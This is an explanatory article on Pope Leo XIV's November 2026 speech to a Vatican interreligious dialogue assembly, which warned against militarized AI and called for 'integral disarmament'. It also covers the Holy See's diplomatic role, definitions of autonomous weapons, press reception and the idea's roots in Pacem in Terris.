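# Pope Leo XIV's November 2026 warning on militarized AI and his call for "integral disarmament"

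## The Holy See, its office for other religions, and what counts as military AI

On 26 November 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a Vatican assembly on relations between religions that the militarization of artificial intelligence threatens peace by giving machines decisions over life and death. He called for a rediscovery of "integral disarmament", which covers attitudes, thoughts and words as well as weapons. The speech drew notice partly because a conference of states in Geneva had ended five days earlier without opening treaty negotiations on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributed that outcome to resistance from those two countries.

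AI takes up one paragraph of the speech, which the Vatican published in Italian as Leo XIV's *Partecipanti alla Plenaria del Dicastero per il Dialogo Interreligioso* (2026). Most of the rest is about dialogue between religions and education for peace.

### The Holy See among states

The Holy See is the government of the Catholic Church under the pope. People often confuse it with Vatican City, the tiny state in Rome that gives it a territorial base and was created by a 1929 treaty with Italy. According to *The Holy See Celebrates 54 Years as Permanent Observer*, by the Holy See's mission to the United Nations, the Holy See makes treaties and exchanges diplomats as the legal equal of a state, and it represents Vatican City abroad. *The Legal Status of the Holy See*, by the legal scholar Cedric Ryngaert, argues that the Holy See is not itself a state, because its remit is spiritual and worldwide,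 but that it has rights in international law that few other non-state bodies enjoy.

The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since April 1964. The Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations* reproduces a General Assembly resolution of July 2004 that lists what the Holy See may do as an observer. It may join the general debate, speak on any agenda item once the member states have spoken, reply to others, and circulate its own papers as official documents. It may not vote or put forward candidates, and it may co-sponsor a draft resolution only if the draft refers to the Holy See.

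The Holy See Mission says the Holy See chose observer status to stay neutral in particular political disputes. It had less choice early on. France, Britain and to some extent the United States opposed the Holy See's membership of the League of Nations, according to CNEWA's *The Holy See at the United Nations*, a history from a papal aid agency, and the American Secretary of State Cordell Hull later thought UN membership "undesirable" for it.

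The Holy See's lack of a vote matters less in disarmament than it might seem, because much of the negotiating takes place among the parties to particular treaties. The Holy See has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Geneva Conventions, the core of the law of armed conflict. It is a full member of the agencies that inspect nuclear energy programmes and police the ban on chemical weapons. It is also a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. The CCW decides by consensus, so on paper the Holy See could block a decision by objecting, as Russia did in November when it objected to the word "negotiate". But every other party can do the same, so this power is of little use to a party that wants a decision.

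No state has to obey the pope, and he has no troops or sanctions to back a request, but he does have access to governments and an audience. Around 2018 the Holy See had diplomatic relations with 182 of the world's 193 countries. Many of those countries have Catholic citizens, officials and soldiers who may take papal teaching as a guide to conscience, whatever their government thinks of it. Specialists also pay attention. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association, a leading American disarmament organisation, ran *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), a feature on Leo's letter about AI.

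Leo used this kind of influence shortly before the Geneva conference. On 30 October, as Silverman reported in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (2026), he encouraged the states due to meet there to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, had made a similar appeal in August. Three weeks after Leo spoke, the conference closed without opening negotiations. One refusal is weak evidence of how much influence a pope has. New rules already had broad support among the states at the conference, but it decides by consensus, so winning more supporters achieves little until someone also persuades every remaining opponent.

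### The Dicastery and its plenary assembly

Cardinal George Jacob Koovakad heads the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, a department of the Roman Curia, the pope's central administration. Pope Paul VI founded it in 1964 under another name. Its present duties come from *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), the constitution with which Pope Francis reorganised the Curia. The Dicastery promotes and supervises the Church's relations with non-Christian religions, except for relations with Judaism, which the department for Christian unity handles. It sponsors studies and conferences, helps bishops train the people who conduct dialogue, and has a commission for relations with Muslims. Peace is among the aims the constitution sets for this work, alongside freedom, social justice and the protection of creation.

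Other Vatican departments handle arms control. The Secretariat of State has a section for relations with states and international organisations, and any other department needs its clearance before issuing a statement on such relations. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development works on preventing and resolving conflicts. Leo was therefore speaking to people who deal with Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, few of whom would ever draft a clause on weapons. His choice of audience helps explain why he spent much more of the speech on what religions can do than on military technology.

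Under Article 26 of *Praedicate Evangelium*, a department handles routine matters in ordinary sessions, to which it need call only the members who live in Rome. It must call all its members to a plenary session, or plenary assembly, which it holds every two years unless its own rules set a longer interval. It informs the pope beforehand and reserves questions of greater importance for these sessions. The members are mostly cardinals and bishops, though priests, members of religious orders and lay people may also serve, and the pope appoints them for five years. Catholic Culture's *Vatican dicastery meets to discuss interreligious dialogue and peace* cited Article 26 when the November assembly opened. The Dicastery also invited its consultors, the experts who advise it, as InfoVaticana reported in *El Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso celebra del 24 al 26* (2026).

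The plenary assembly can set the direction of the Dicastery's work, and the audience at the end gives the pope a chance to influence that direction. As a Curia department, the Dicastery cannot make laws and must submit decisions of major importance to the pope for approval.

This work rests on *Nostra Aetate* ("In our time"), an October 1965 declaration by the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–1965 meeting of the world's Catholic bishops. Earlier Catholic teaching had treated other religions largely as errors from which people needed rescue. The council declared that the Church "rejects nothing of what is true and holy" in them. Leo quoted that line to the Dicastery, according to Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The longest-lasting change concerned Jews. In remarks published by Catholic Review, Leo called the chapter on Judaism the heart of the declaration. He said that no earlier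 doctrinal text had explained the Jewish roots of Christianity on an explicitly theological basis, and he stressed the declaration's stand against antisemitism and discrimination based on race or religion.

*Nostra Aetate* made it possible for a pope to approach other religions as partners in a shared task. Without that, a papal appeal for religions to help disarm the world would make little sense. The declaration did not present all religions as equally true, however. In November Leo XIV described dialogue as an expression of the Church's mission to lead others to Christ and insisted that dialogue, properly understood, does not weaken that mission.

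### How much authority the speech has

Leo has addressed military AI in texts of differing authority. The highest in rank is an encyclical, a papal letter of high teaching authority. His first, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is dated 15 May 2026 and concerns the protection of the human person in an age of AI. Next comes the message that popes issue each year for the World Day of Peace on 1 January; the 2026 message was the fifty-ninth. A speech to an audience ranks below both.

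The order is a guide to how much weight a statement carries, but Catholic teaching does not apply it mechanically. *Lumen Gentium*, the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, tells Catholics to judge what a pope means to teach by the kind of document he uses, how often he repeats the point and how he phrases it. A remark in a speech can therefore carry considerable weight if it restates something he has taught elsewhere.

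Much of the November paragraph on AI draws on earlier papal documents. Leo XIV refers his listeners to *Pope Leo's Message for the World Day of Peace, January 1, 2026* for the sentence about machines and life-and-death decisions. His warning about the temptation to "weaponize even thoughts and words" also comes from that message, almost unchanged. His claim that disarmament must reach people's souls relies on *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII's 1963 encyclical. He also quotes *Magnifica Humanitas*, but one paragraph earlier, for its appeal to meet, talk and negotiate.

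The speech therefore made no Church law and put no proposal to governments. It shows what Leo chose to stress before this audience, but he explains his reasons in the longer texts. What he left out is weak evidence of his views. He did not mention a treaty in the paragraph on AI, for instance, but he had asked for steps toward a ban less than a month before. He made that request in an address too, so his most specific words on the subject are not always in his most authoritative documents.

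### Weapons, advice and human control

The militarization of AI is the adoption of AI for military purposes, which include far more than weapons. An army may use AI to translate intercepted calls, forecast engine failures or sort satellite images. The Pope's November warning concerned decisions about life and death. The debate about these decisions relies on three terms.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose a soldier launches a drone over a stretch of front line. The drone compares what its camera picks up with stored images of tanks and dives on the first match. The soldier chose the area and the type of target, but no person chose that particular tank. The definition does not depend on how advanced the software is. A warship's defensive gun also meets the definition when the crew switches it to automatic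 and it fires on incoming missiles by itself. Diplomats usually call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. It might search drone footage and phone records and rank twenty buildings by how likely each is to house a command post. An officer then approves some strikes and rejects others. Aircraft carry out the approved strikes, while the software has no weapon attached and launches nothing.

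Human control is the requirement that a person understand, decide on and answer for each use of lethal force. An officer exercises it over a strike on a building if they have looked at recent pictures of the building, know what the program's ranking is based on and how often it is wrong, have time to refuse, and will face an inquiry if the building turns out to be a school. Governments and campaigners disagree about how much of this is enough. Leo's phrase on 30 October, in Silverman's report, was "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". That means much the same, although "oversight" could describe something looser, such as a person who watches a weapon at work and steps in only if something looks wrong.

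The phrase "the machine decides" is imprecise because an attack involves several choices: what kind of thing to attack, where to look for it, which particular object to hit, when to strike and whether to break off. Armed forces can hand some of these over to a machine and keep the rest, as the following invented cases illustrate.

| Arrangement | Left to the machine | Left to a person |
|---|---|---|
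| An officer investigates each building on a computer's list for several hours | Suggesting and ranking targets | Choosing each target, timing the strike, calling it off |
| An officer approves each name on a computer's list in a few seconds | Suggesting and ranking targets, and in practice often choosing them | Giving formal approval |
| A pilot picks out a truck, and the drone steers itself for the last kilometre | Following and hitting the truck | Choosing the truck and starting the attack |
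| A drone searches an area for anything that matches a stored profile | Choosing the target and the moment | Choosing the area, the profile and the time of launch |
| A ship's gun fires on missiles in automatic mode | Choosing the target and the moment | Switching the gun on and off |

Only the searching drone and the ship's gun are clearly autonomous weapons under the definition. Yet the gun shoots at missiles over open water, while the hurried officer may be sending people to their deaths based on a score that nobody has checked. A ban on all autonomous weapons would prohibit the gun but not the officer's conduct, whereas a rule requiring real human judgement before anyone is killed could prohibit the officer's conduct and allow the gun. The self-steering drone differs from both, because saying that "the machine decided" to hit the truck would understate the pilot's responsibility.

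Speakers draw the line in different places, often without saying so. Before the Geneva conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons would mean for the wider problem of "algorithmic warfare". After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted "AI in the targeting cycle" as part of autonomous weapons technology, in a statement that Løvold quoted. On that view, some decision-support systems would be part of the problem too. Guterres and Spoljaric put their red line at "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", which would permit the ship's gun as long as it fires only at missiles.

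Leo XIV named neither kind of system in the November paragraph. He spoke of entrusting life-and-death decisions to machines "sempre più" (more and more). Read strictly, his words describe a weapon that selects its own targets. But "more and more" also fits a slower change, in which officers keep the right to reject a computer's suggestions but exercise that right less often.

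## What the November 2026 plenary discussed and what the Pope said

The Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue held its fifteenth plenary assembly in Rome from 24 to 26 November 2026. Cardinal Koovakad chaired the assembly, whose theme was "The Contribution of Interreligious Dialogue to Educating for Unarmed and Disarming Peace". Leo XIV received the participants on the last day in the Hall of the Consistory of the Apostolic Palace.

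"Unarmed and disarming" is Leo's own phrase. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development explained the two adjectives in *Peace be with you all* (2025), which announced the theme of his message for the 2026 World Day of Peace. Peace is unarmed when it does not rest on fear, threats or weapons, and disarming when it can resolve conflicts, open hearts and create trust. Koovakad's department, the Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue, had already used the phrase in May 2026 in the title of *Buddhists and Christians for an "Unarmed and Disarming" Peace* (2026), a greeting for Vesak, the feast that recalls the main events of the Buddha's life.

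### The programme

According to InfoVaticana, which previewed the assembly, the participants were to approach the theme from five directions:

- the geopolitical situation, with political and ethical approaches to peace
- the theological foundations of peace and of dialogue
- AI and human relations, with the opportunities and challenges for human dignity
- education and reconciliation, including the "healing of memories", a church term for work on the grievances that communities carry from past conflicts
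- prayer, spirituality and witness, with Assisi as a model of peace

After the talks, participants were to exchange views in sessions organised by continent.

AI was therefore on the agenda before the Pope spoke, but under the heading of human relations, a much wider subject than war. A talk under that heading could have covered chatbots that people confide in or hatred that spreads online, and a speaker on geopolitics could have brought up armed drones. Reports of the assembly do not include what anyone said about AI, and no closing statement seems to have followed. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Leo was responding to the members' discussion when he raised the military use of AI, or adding a concern of his own.

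Monsignor Indunil Kodithuwakku, the Dicastery's secretary, was due to review its work over the past four years. That period begins around June 2022, when Francis welcomed participants in an earlier plenary of the Dicastery (Francis, 2022, *The Pope*). In August 2026 the Dicastery organised its first conference of Christians and Confucians, in South Korea, on universal fraternity, virtuous leadership and care for the environment. In October Koovakad became the first head of the Dicastery to visit the United Kingdom since 2013 (Adibuah, 2026, *Papa Leão XIV alerta*). This recent work had little to do with weapons.

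The only outside guest named in the programme was Angeliki Ziaka, who represented the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches to which the Catholic Church does not belong. Light of Truth's *Dicastery for Interreligious Dialogue and WCC reaffirm common commitment* dates cooperation between the dicastery and the council to 1977. Their staff meet every year, and in February 2025 they were preparing for the fiftieth anniversary.

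Assisi, the Italian hill town of Saint Francis, is on the list because Pope John Paul II invited leaders of the world's religions there in October 1986 to pray for peace, each in their own tradition. Some traditionalist Catholics have objected ever since that the event put all religions on the same level. Koovakad answered them a few weeks before the plenary, in a speech at the Antonianum, a Franciscan university in Rome. He said that Assisi 1986 "enters into" the ordinary teaching of the Church, according to InfoVaticana. Assisi hosted a new peace meeting on 27 October for the fortieth anniversary. In a video message, Leo called on people to "rebuild peace everywhere, not prepare for more wars" (O'Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo to interfaith peace meeting*). Three days later the Dicastery invited Christians and Hindus to pray for peace in the "spirit of Assisi".

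The emphasis on education also had a recent precedent. In September, three Vatican departments, including Koovakad's and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, issued *A Journey of Hope* (2026), a joint note on sixty years of *Nostra Aetate*. One of its headings refers to a "pedagogy of dialogue" that the Church should develop further, and another to "persistent resistance and misunderstandings". Leo addressed both subjects in November.

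### Who was in the room

The Dicastery had called its own members and consultors to Rome, plus Ziaka, and Catholic World Report described a private audience with the Dicastery's members. Some reports described the Pope's audience as about 70 representatives of various countries, which sounds like a meeting of diplomats or religious leaders.

Leo's greeting is consistent with that account. He addressed "Eminences, Beatitudes, Excellencies", the titles of cardinals, patriarchs and bishops, followed by priests and "dear brothers and sisters in Christ". He did not greet ambassadors or guests of other faiths, or say how many people were present. He may not have named every group in the room, but a pope would normally acknowledge visiting Muslims or Buddhists. The origin of the figure of 70 is unclear, but if it is right, it most likely counts members and consultors, who come from many countries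 but do not represent them.

When Leo said that religions have an essential role in disarmament, he was addressing Christians whose job is to talk with people of other religions, not the leaders of those religions, who would hear the appeal only if someone passed it on.

### Dialogue as part of the Church's mission

Leo XIV began with a theological argument. God wants everyone to be saved and to know the truth, according to the First Letter to Timothy. This plan is fulfilled in Jesus, who calls himself "the way, and the truth, and the life" in John's Gospel. The Church therefore finds in Christ both the source of its mission to spread the Gospel and a guide for its encounter with other religions. It can recognise in those religions what *Ad Gentes*, the Second Vatican Council's decree on missionary work, calls "seeds of the Word". These are traces of the truth that Christians believe God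 revealed fully in Christ.

From this, Leo concluded that dialogue is one form of the Church's mission to lead others to an encounter with Christ. He referred to *Redemptoris Missio*, John Paul II's 1990 encyclical. He said that such dialogue does not compromise the Gospel.

The passage answers a charge that Cardinal Koovakad had been facing all year, that interreligious dialogue implies all religions are equivalent. InfoVaticana's *The Vatican official in charge of interreligious dialogue rejects the idea* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer in June that papal visits to mosques and synagogues do not imply this. Catholics who make the charge fear that dialogue is replacing efforts to convert people.

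A Muslim or Hindu might have the opposite worry. If dialogue is meant to lead people to Christ, they could wonder whether their Catholic partner wants their help with peace or wants to convert them. Leo did not address this worry in the speech. He said that dialogue "bears witness to a harmony founded on truth", but he was defending dialogue to Catholics, and a speech to other religions would need a different defence. This matters in practice because his appeal for disarmament later in the speech depends on religions working together.

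### A fragmented world

Turning to politics, Leo saw a paradox in peoples and nations becoming more connected while fear, rivalry and exclusion keep driving them apart. He said that armed conflicts, weakening trust in multilateral cooperation, and the manipulation of religion for political ends challenge the Church to renew its work for peace, and that it must stand beside everyone whose dignity is under threat.

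He gave no examples. He had said more about the misuse of religion in *Pope Leo's Message for the World Day of Peace*, where he complained that people increasingly "drag the language of faith into political battles", treat nationalism as holy and use religion to excuse violence. In November he reduced this to a single phrase and did not say which governments or movements he had in mind. His reference to weakening cooperation would have suited the Geneva conference, but he did not mention the conference.

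Many people want peace, Leo said, but, in another phrase from the same message, "a great sense of powerlessness" fills them. He responded with an appeal from *Magnifica Humanitas*: "Let us meet, let us talk, let us negotiate!" This was the closest the speech came to a diplomatic request. His use of "negotiate" is poor evidence that he was replying to Russia, which had objected to the word in Geneva, because he was quoting a text he had dated in May. He added, from the encyclical's next paragraph, that a message of peace lies at the centre of the great spiritual paths.

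### The paragraph on AI

The next paragraph mentions AI only in the first of its five sentences. Leo said there that technological advances also put peace at risk because they promote the militarization of AI, with "decisions concerning life and death being increasingly entrusted to machines", in the English wording of Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo*. He was paraphrasing the World Day of Peace message, which he cites with "cf." The word "also" ("inoltre" in Italian) adds AI to the threats he had just listed, without ranking it above them.

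In this sentence, Leo did not say who entrusts these decisions to machines. The Italian version makes the advances themselves the grammatical subject, and the English version names no one. Most of the argument about military AI concerns responsibility. A programmer sets the threshold at which software labels something a target, a commander decides to use the software, and a government buys it and writes the rules. Each of them hands over part of a decision. To learn which of them Leo thought should act differently, a listener would have had to look in his longer texts.

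He then said that these and other challenges that technology brings "invite us to rediscover the meaning of 'integral disarmament'". He said that political agreements or reductions in weapons cannot achieve this on their own. He put "integral disarmament" in quotation marks but gave no reference. The phrase belongs to the tradition of *Pacem in Terris*, which he cited two sentences later.

Leo said that integral disarmament "cannot be achieved only" through agreements, so he treated agreements as insufficient rather than useless. Someone who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons can accept that statement. A government that opposes a treaty might also quote it as a reason to work on trust first and leave law for later. But less than a month earlier, Leo had asked states to take steps toward a ban, which counts against that reading.

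Leo then said that people need "a profound transformation of hearts and minds" to face these challenges. In support, he cited John XXIII's teaching that the arms race cannot be stopped unless disarmament is so complete that it reaches people's souls.

Leo's paraphrase of John XXIII, that no arms race will stop without a change of heart, is a stronger claim than the one about agreements. A person can believe that treaties are not enough and still expect them to slow an arms race among states that distrust each other. Leo did not argue for the stronger claim in November or explain why it should apply to AI in particular. Two armies could in principle each require an officer's approval before any strike, out of self-interest or fear of accidents, while remaining hostile to each other. Such a rule might not last without some trust, but Leo did not address that question in the speech.

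In the last sentence, Leo said religions have "an essential role to play", which includes guarding against the growing temptation "to weaponize even thoughts and words". That phrase again comes from the World Day of Peace message, where Leo goes straight on to discuss the misuse of faith in politics and the great spiritual traditions, which teach people to look beyond blood ties and ethnicity. He was thinking at least mainly of how people speak about their enemies, and of clergy who lend religious language to a war. The phrase can sound like a reference to mind-reading devices or machine-made propaganda because it follows a warning about AI. Leo did not mention propaganda written by AI, though it would fall under the same warning.

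In the paragraph on AI, Leo asked nothing of governments, not even a treaty, and named no weapon, army, state or company. His 30 October appeal for a ban was much more specific. He made it on the day he met AI researchers and experts at the Vatican, according to Gestión's *Papa León XIV* (2026). He said then that AI "has to be disarmed", according to ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026).

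The difference is most likely due to the audience, which had met to discuss education. The timing may also have mattered, since the conference was over and no vote was pending. Under either explanation, Leo could have held the same view throughout.

Another meeting on 26 November supports the point about audience. Leo spoke to more than 250 heads of religious orders, whose assembly had the motto "Walking together towards an unarmed and disarming peace". He answered six questions without a prepared text, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV pide a más de 250 superiores generales* (2026). The last was about using AI to promote human dignity and the care of creation. He called AI a new instrument that human intelligence must guide, "with its conscience and its freedom". The report of his answer contains nothing about weapons, though he raised the military use of AI with the other group he addressed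 that day.

The Pope is likely to say more to governments soon. In August, Di Bussolo reported in *El Papa* that the next World Day of Peace, on 1 January 2027, will have the theme "Disarm technology, serve peace", with politics as a "preventive responsibility". The Vatican released the previous message, Leo XIV's *La pace sia con tutti voi* (2025), on 18 December, so the new one may appear within weeks.

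### Education and everyday dialogue

The rest of the speech was about education, which the assembly had met to discuss. Leo called concord a gift of God that people must still cultivate by forming consciences. He wanted it to become "an interior disposition", a habit of respecting each person's dignity when dealing with others. He said this patient work can overcome hatred, resentment and indifference.

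He also returned to technology here, saying that fear and prejudice spread easily, especially in digital environments. He asked for a "culture of encounter" that would help young people to communicate responsibly, judge wisely and build bridges across their differences. This makes the "transformation of hearts and minds" in the previous paragraph somewhat more concrete. A small example would be a teenager who learns to check a rumour about a local mosque before sharing it. That is far removed from weapons that select their own targets, and Leo did not explain the connection.

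The Pope then said that education for peace necessarily includes education in dialogue, and that it will bear lasting fruit only if the whole People of God shares the task. "People of God" is the Second Vatican Council's term for the Church as a body of believers, both lay and clergy. Dialogue "cannot be left only to specialists", he said, according to InfoVaticana's *León XIV pide al Dicasterio para el Diálogo Interreligioso un diálogo* (2026), translated here from Spanish. He said it needs room in families, parishes, schools and workplaces, as part of daily life and not merely as a tactic or a tool.

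Most of the people listening were specialists, and the remark was probably the most practical thing he told them. He was asking them to put more effort in future into helping ordinary Catholics talk to their neighbours, in addition to holding their own meetings with religious leaders. He set no programme, deadline or budget. He asked each local Church, meaning each diocese, to sow seeds of trust, mutual understanding and fraternity as its circumstances allow. Over time, he said, these can serve harmony and the full development of every person.

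Leo ended by asking his listeners never to tire of building bridges and overcoming divisions. He also asked them to bear witness to hope and peace, which he called gifts of the risen Lord.

### Press coverage and reception

News outlets reported the same text quite differently. The Portuguese agency Lusa led with AI in a report that the Lisbon newspaper Observador ran as *Papa alerta para militarização da IA e defende diálogo inter-religioso* (2026). The headline puts the warning about militarized AI before the defence of interreligious dialogue. However, the summary beneath it covers the Church's missionary vocation and the need to transform people's souls, and does not mention AI.

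Several Catholic outlets led with evangelization. Catholic Culture's headline described interreligious dialogue, "rightly understood", as an expression of evangelization, although the article quoted the warning about AI at length. InfoVaticana, a conservative Spanish-language site, ran a headline about dialogue that does not dilute the Gospel or the mission, and put the militarization of AI in the subheading. The Catholic Herald made a similar point in its headline, *Authentic interreligious dialogue does not compromise the Gospel, says Pope* (2026). Many readers of these outlets care whether dialogue weakens the faith, and Leo had answered that clearly.

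Other outlets emphasized different subjects. Catholic World Report opened with dialogue as a way to end the arms race. Brazil's Gazeta do Povo ran Adibuah's text of the same report in Portuguese, under a headline saying that even thoughts are being turned into weapons, which makes a figure of speech sound like news of a technology. The Vatican's news service put the closing line about building bridges in its headline, judging by the copy in Zazoom's *Il Papa* (2026). In Peru, Crónica Viva's *Papa León XIV pide promover una cultura del encuentro en los jóvenes* (2026) led with young people and digital life and put the alert about AI at the end of its headline. It also printed the sentence about machines as a quotation from the World Day of Peace message, although Leo had only paraphrased that message.

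Two of these eight headlines mention AI. The sample is small and mostly Catholic, so it provides little evidence about the world's press as a whole. That proportion fits the speech fairly well, since Leo named AI as one of several threats to peace and gave it one sentence of its own. A reader who saw only Lusa's headline would have overestimated how much he said about AI, while the Catholic Herald's headline left it out.

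By early December no government, campaign group or leader of another religion seems to have responded publicly to the speech. Leo had made no specific request of governments in it, and the campaigners' immediate concern was the outcome in Geneva. He did give the Dicastery's members and the dioceses a task, but it would take months or years to see whether they had taken it up.

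## The Pope's case that disarmament must reach hearts and minds

In the November speech, Leo gave one sentence of John XXIII's teaching on disarmament and almost none of the reasoning behind it. John XXIII set out that reasoning in *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth", 1963), and Leo developed it in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 and in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### John XXIII on fear and weapons

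In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and John XXIII appealed to both sides to negotiate. He published *Pacem in Terris* the following April, shortly after the crisis (Vatican News, *The popes since WWII*, 2024). By then the two governments had cautiously begun to improve relations.

John XXIII began his passage on disarmament by objecting that rich countries were putting money and talent into weapons while poorer ones lacked help to develop. He traced the build-up to a common belief that only an equal balance of weapons can keep the peace. That belief leads countries to arm when their rivals do, and to feel entitled to atomic weapons once another country has them. People therefore live in constant fear. He doubted that anyone would deliberately start a nuclear war, but he thought an accident might start one. He also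 conceded that nuclear weapons deter.

His first demands were political. He wanted simultaneous stockpile cuts by all the countries concerned, a ban on nuclear weapons, and a general agreement with "an effective system of mutual control", under which each side could check on the other.

He then argued that nobody can stop the arms race, or reduce or abolish weapons, unless disarmament is complete enough to "reach men's very souls", in the Vatican's English version. He said that everyone must help to banish the fear and expectation of war, and that states must seek peace in mutual trust rather than in equal armaments.

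The phrase "integral disarmament" comes from the Italian version of the text Leo cites and does not appear in the English version. In the Italian, which the Catholic peace magazine Mosaico di pace reproduces, ending the arms race is "impossible or nearly so" unless people "at the same time" pursue a *disarmo integrale* that also dismantles the war mentality in people's minds.

The Italian wording makes the claim easier to defend. "Or nearly so" allows for an arms treaty between states that still distrust each other, and "at the same time" means that governments need not wait for a change of heart before they cut weapons. Leo's paraphrase in the November speech follows the blunter version, in which stopping the arms race is impossible. But the Italian text of his World Day of Peace message, in the leaflet from the Diocese of San Miniato (2025), quotes the softer one. The word "impossible"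 in the speech is therefore weak evidence of how strong a claim he meant to make.

### The phrase from 1963 to Leo XIV

Leo credits John XXIII as the first pope to advocate integral disarmament. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, did the same when he presented Leo's message to journalists, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference to present the Message for the World Day of Peace* (2025). "Integral" here means "whole". John XXIII meant disarmament that includes people's minds as well as their arsenals.

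Later popes kept the idea, though they did not always use the phrase. John Paul II's message to the United Nations (1982) describes how mutual distrust leads each state to believe or fear that others are planning war, so it sees no choice but to prepare a force large enough to answer an attack. In it, he judged nuclear deterrence still morally acceptable, provided it was a step towards gradual disarmament.

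In 2008 the Vatican's council for justice and peace used the phrase in the title of a seminar, "Prospects for Integral Disarmament", which opened on 11 April, the encyclical's forty-fifth anniversary. Benedict XVI (2008) wrote the *Letter of His Holiness Benedict XVI to Cardinal Renato Raffaele Martino* for the seminar. AsiaNews' *"Holistic disarmament" at a meeting of Justice and Peace* (2008) explained the term as disarmament of weapons but "even before this" of the human heart. Benedict told the participants that people must first disarm their own hearts, according to Vatican Radio's *Pope Calls for People to Disarm their Hearts* (2008), though he also reaffirmed each state's right to self-defence. Both accounts put the heart first, whereas John XXIII had wanted the two kinds of disarmament to happen together.

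The Vatican again linked integral disarmament to treaties in November 2017, when it held a conference on that subject and on a world free of nuclear weapons. The Berkley Center's *Pacem in Terris and a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) explains that the conference followed that year's treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Francis used the phrase in April 2023, in an article for the encyclical's sixtieth anniversary that highlighted Russia's war on Ukraine. The National Catholic Reporter's *On 60th anniversary of 'Pacem in Terris,' pope calls for disarmament* quotes him as saying that people must have the courage to "demilitarize" their hearts and to stop stockpiling weapons. He expected some readers to find this utopian but called it "healthy realism", according to the Catholic News Service text of the same report. Leo later used "healthy realism" as a heading in *Magnifica Humanitas*.

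### Leo's message for 1 January 2026

Before Leo took up John XXIII's phrase, he had used one of his own. On the evening of his election, 8 May 2025, he wished the crowd Christ's peace from the balcony of Saint Peter's, calling it "unarmed and disarming, humble and persevering". "Unarmed and disarming" has since become a motto for Catholic peace work. Leo sent his *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to the Participants* (2026) to a meeting in Assisi called "Unarmed and Disarming Peace".

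Leo's World Day of Peace message, dated 8 December 2025, has one part on "unarmed" and another on "disarming". In the first, he recalls that Jesus told Peter to put his sword away, and that this refusal to fight troubled the disciples. In the second, he points to the birth of Jesus, writing that God came as a defenceless child and that nothing changes people as much as a child does.

Leo also planned to give signed copies of the message to visiting heads of state, and Vatican ambassadors were to pass it to their host governments, according to the Catholic News Service report *Pope urges people to protect, cultivate even smallest signs of peace, hope*.

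Leo is harsher on deterrence than John XXIII was. Leo writes that the deterrent power of military might, especially nuclear weapons, rests on irrational relations between nations, governed by fear and domination rather than law, justice and trust. To support this, he quotes John XXIII on people's constant fear and the risk of accidental war, but ends the quotation just before the sentence in which John XXIII concedes that the weapons deter. The message therefore does not answer the main argument for deterrence, that fear of retaliation may have prevented wars.

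He comes closer to answering it in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that today's conflicts involve many more forces and battlefields than the two-sided Cold War, which makes a balance of threats more fragile. He also calls it an error to think that nuclear deterrence is indispensable to security. It is plausible that having more armed parties makes deterrence riskier, since any of them could misread a threat, but a government might still accept that risk if it thought the alternative was worse.

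Leo then writes that global military spending rose by 9.4% in 2024, to $2,718 billion, or 2.5% of the world's economic output. He cites the 2025 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which adjusts yearly growth for inflation. The total and the share are consistent, since they imply a world economy of about $109 trillion, close to the usual estimates for that year. Governments' reasons for spending the money can't be inferred from these figures, because budgets would rise whether fear was producing more fear, as Leo believes, or governments were responding sensibly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

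He also objects to a change in education. He sees schools, universities and media spreading a sense of threat and an idea of security based only on arms, instead of passing on the memory of the twentieth century's millions of victims. This complaint helps explain why a plenary assembly on education took his phrase as its theme.

In the message's short passage on AI, Leo identifies who hands decisions over to machines, which he did not do in the November speech. He blames a "growing tendency among political and military leaders to shirk responsibility" for decisions about life and death, as well as large private economic and financial interests that he says are driving states in this direction. He uses AI as an example of the wider problem, and adds that denouncing those interests will not be enough unless people's consciences also awaken.

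Leo's message does not explain why AI should make states more afraid of one another, but *Magnifica Humanitas* partly does. He writes there that attackers can use AI to help run cyberattacks and influence campaigns, and that the victim often cannot tell who was responsible. That uncertainty raises the risk that the victim overreacts or retaliates against the wrong country. If he is right, then even when no autonomous weapon is involved, AI adds to the fear that John XXIII described.

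### Disarming words

In the message, Leo immediately follows the passage on integral disarmament with a warning about turning "even thoughts and words" into weapons. He calls the religious blessing of nationalism and violence a form of blasphemy and says believers must refute it above all by how they live.

In *Magnifica Humanitas* he applies the point to everyone. The encyclical proposes five paths to what he calls a civilization of love, and the first is to disarm words. "Let us disarm words and we will help to disarm the world", he writes, repeating his own earlier remark. He asks readers to examine whether their words carry prejudice or aggression, hidden or open. The other four paths are justice, attention to victims, a healthy realism, and dialogue together with international cooperation, including through the United Nations.

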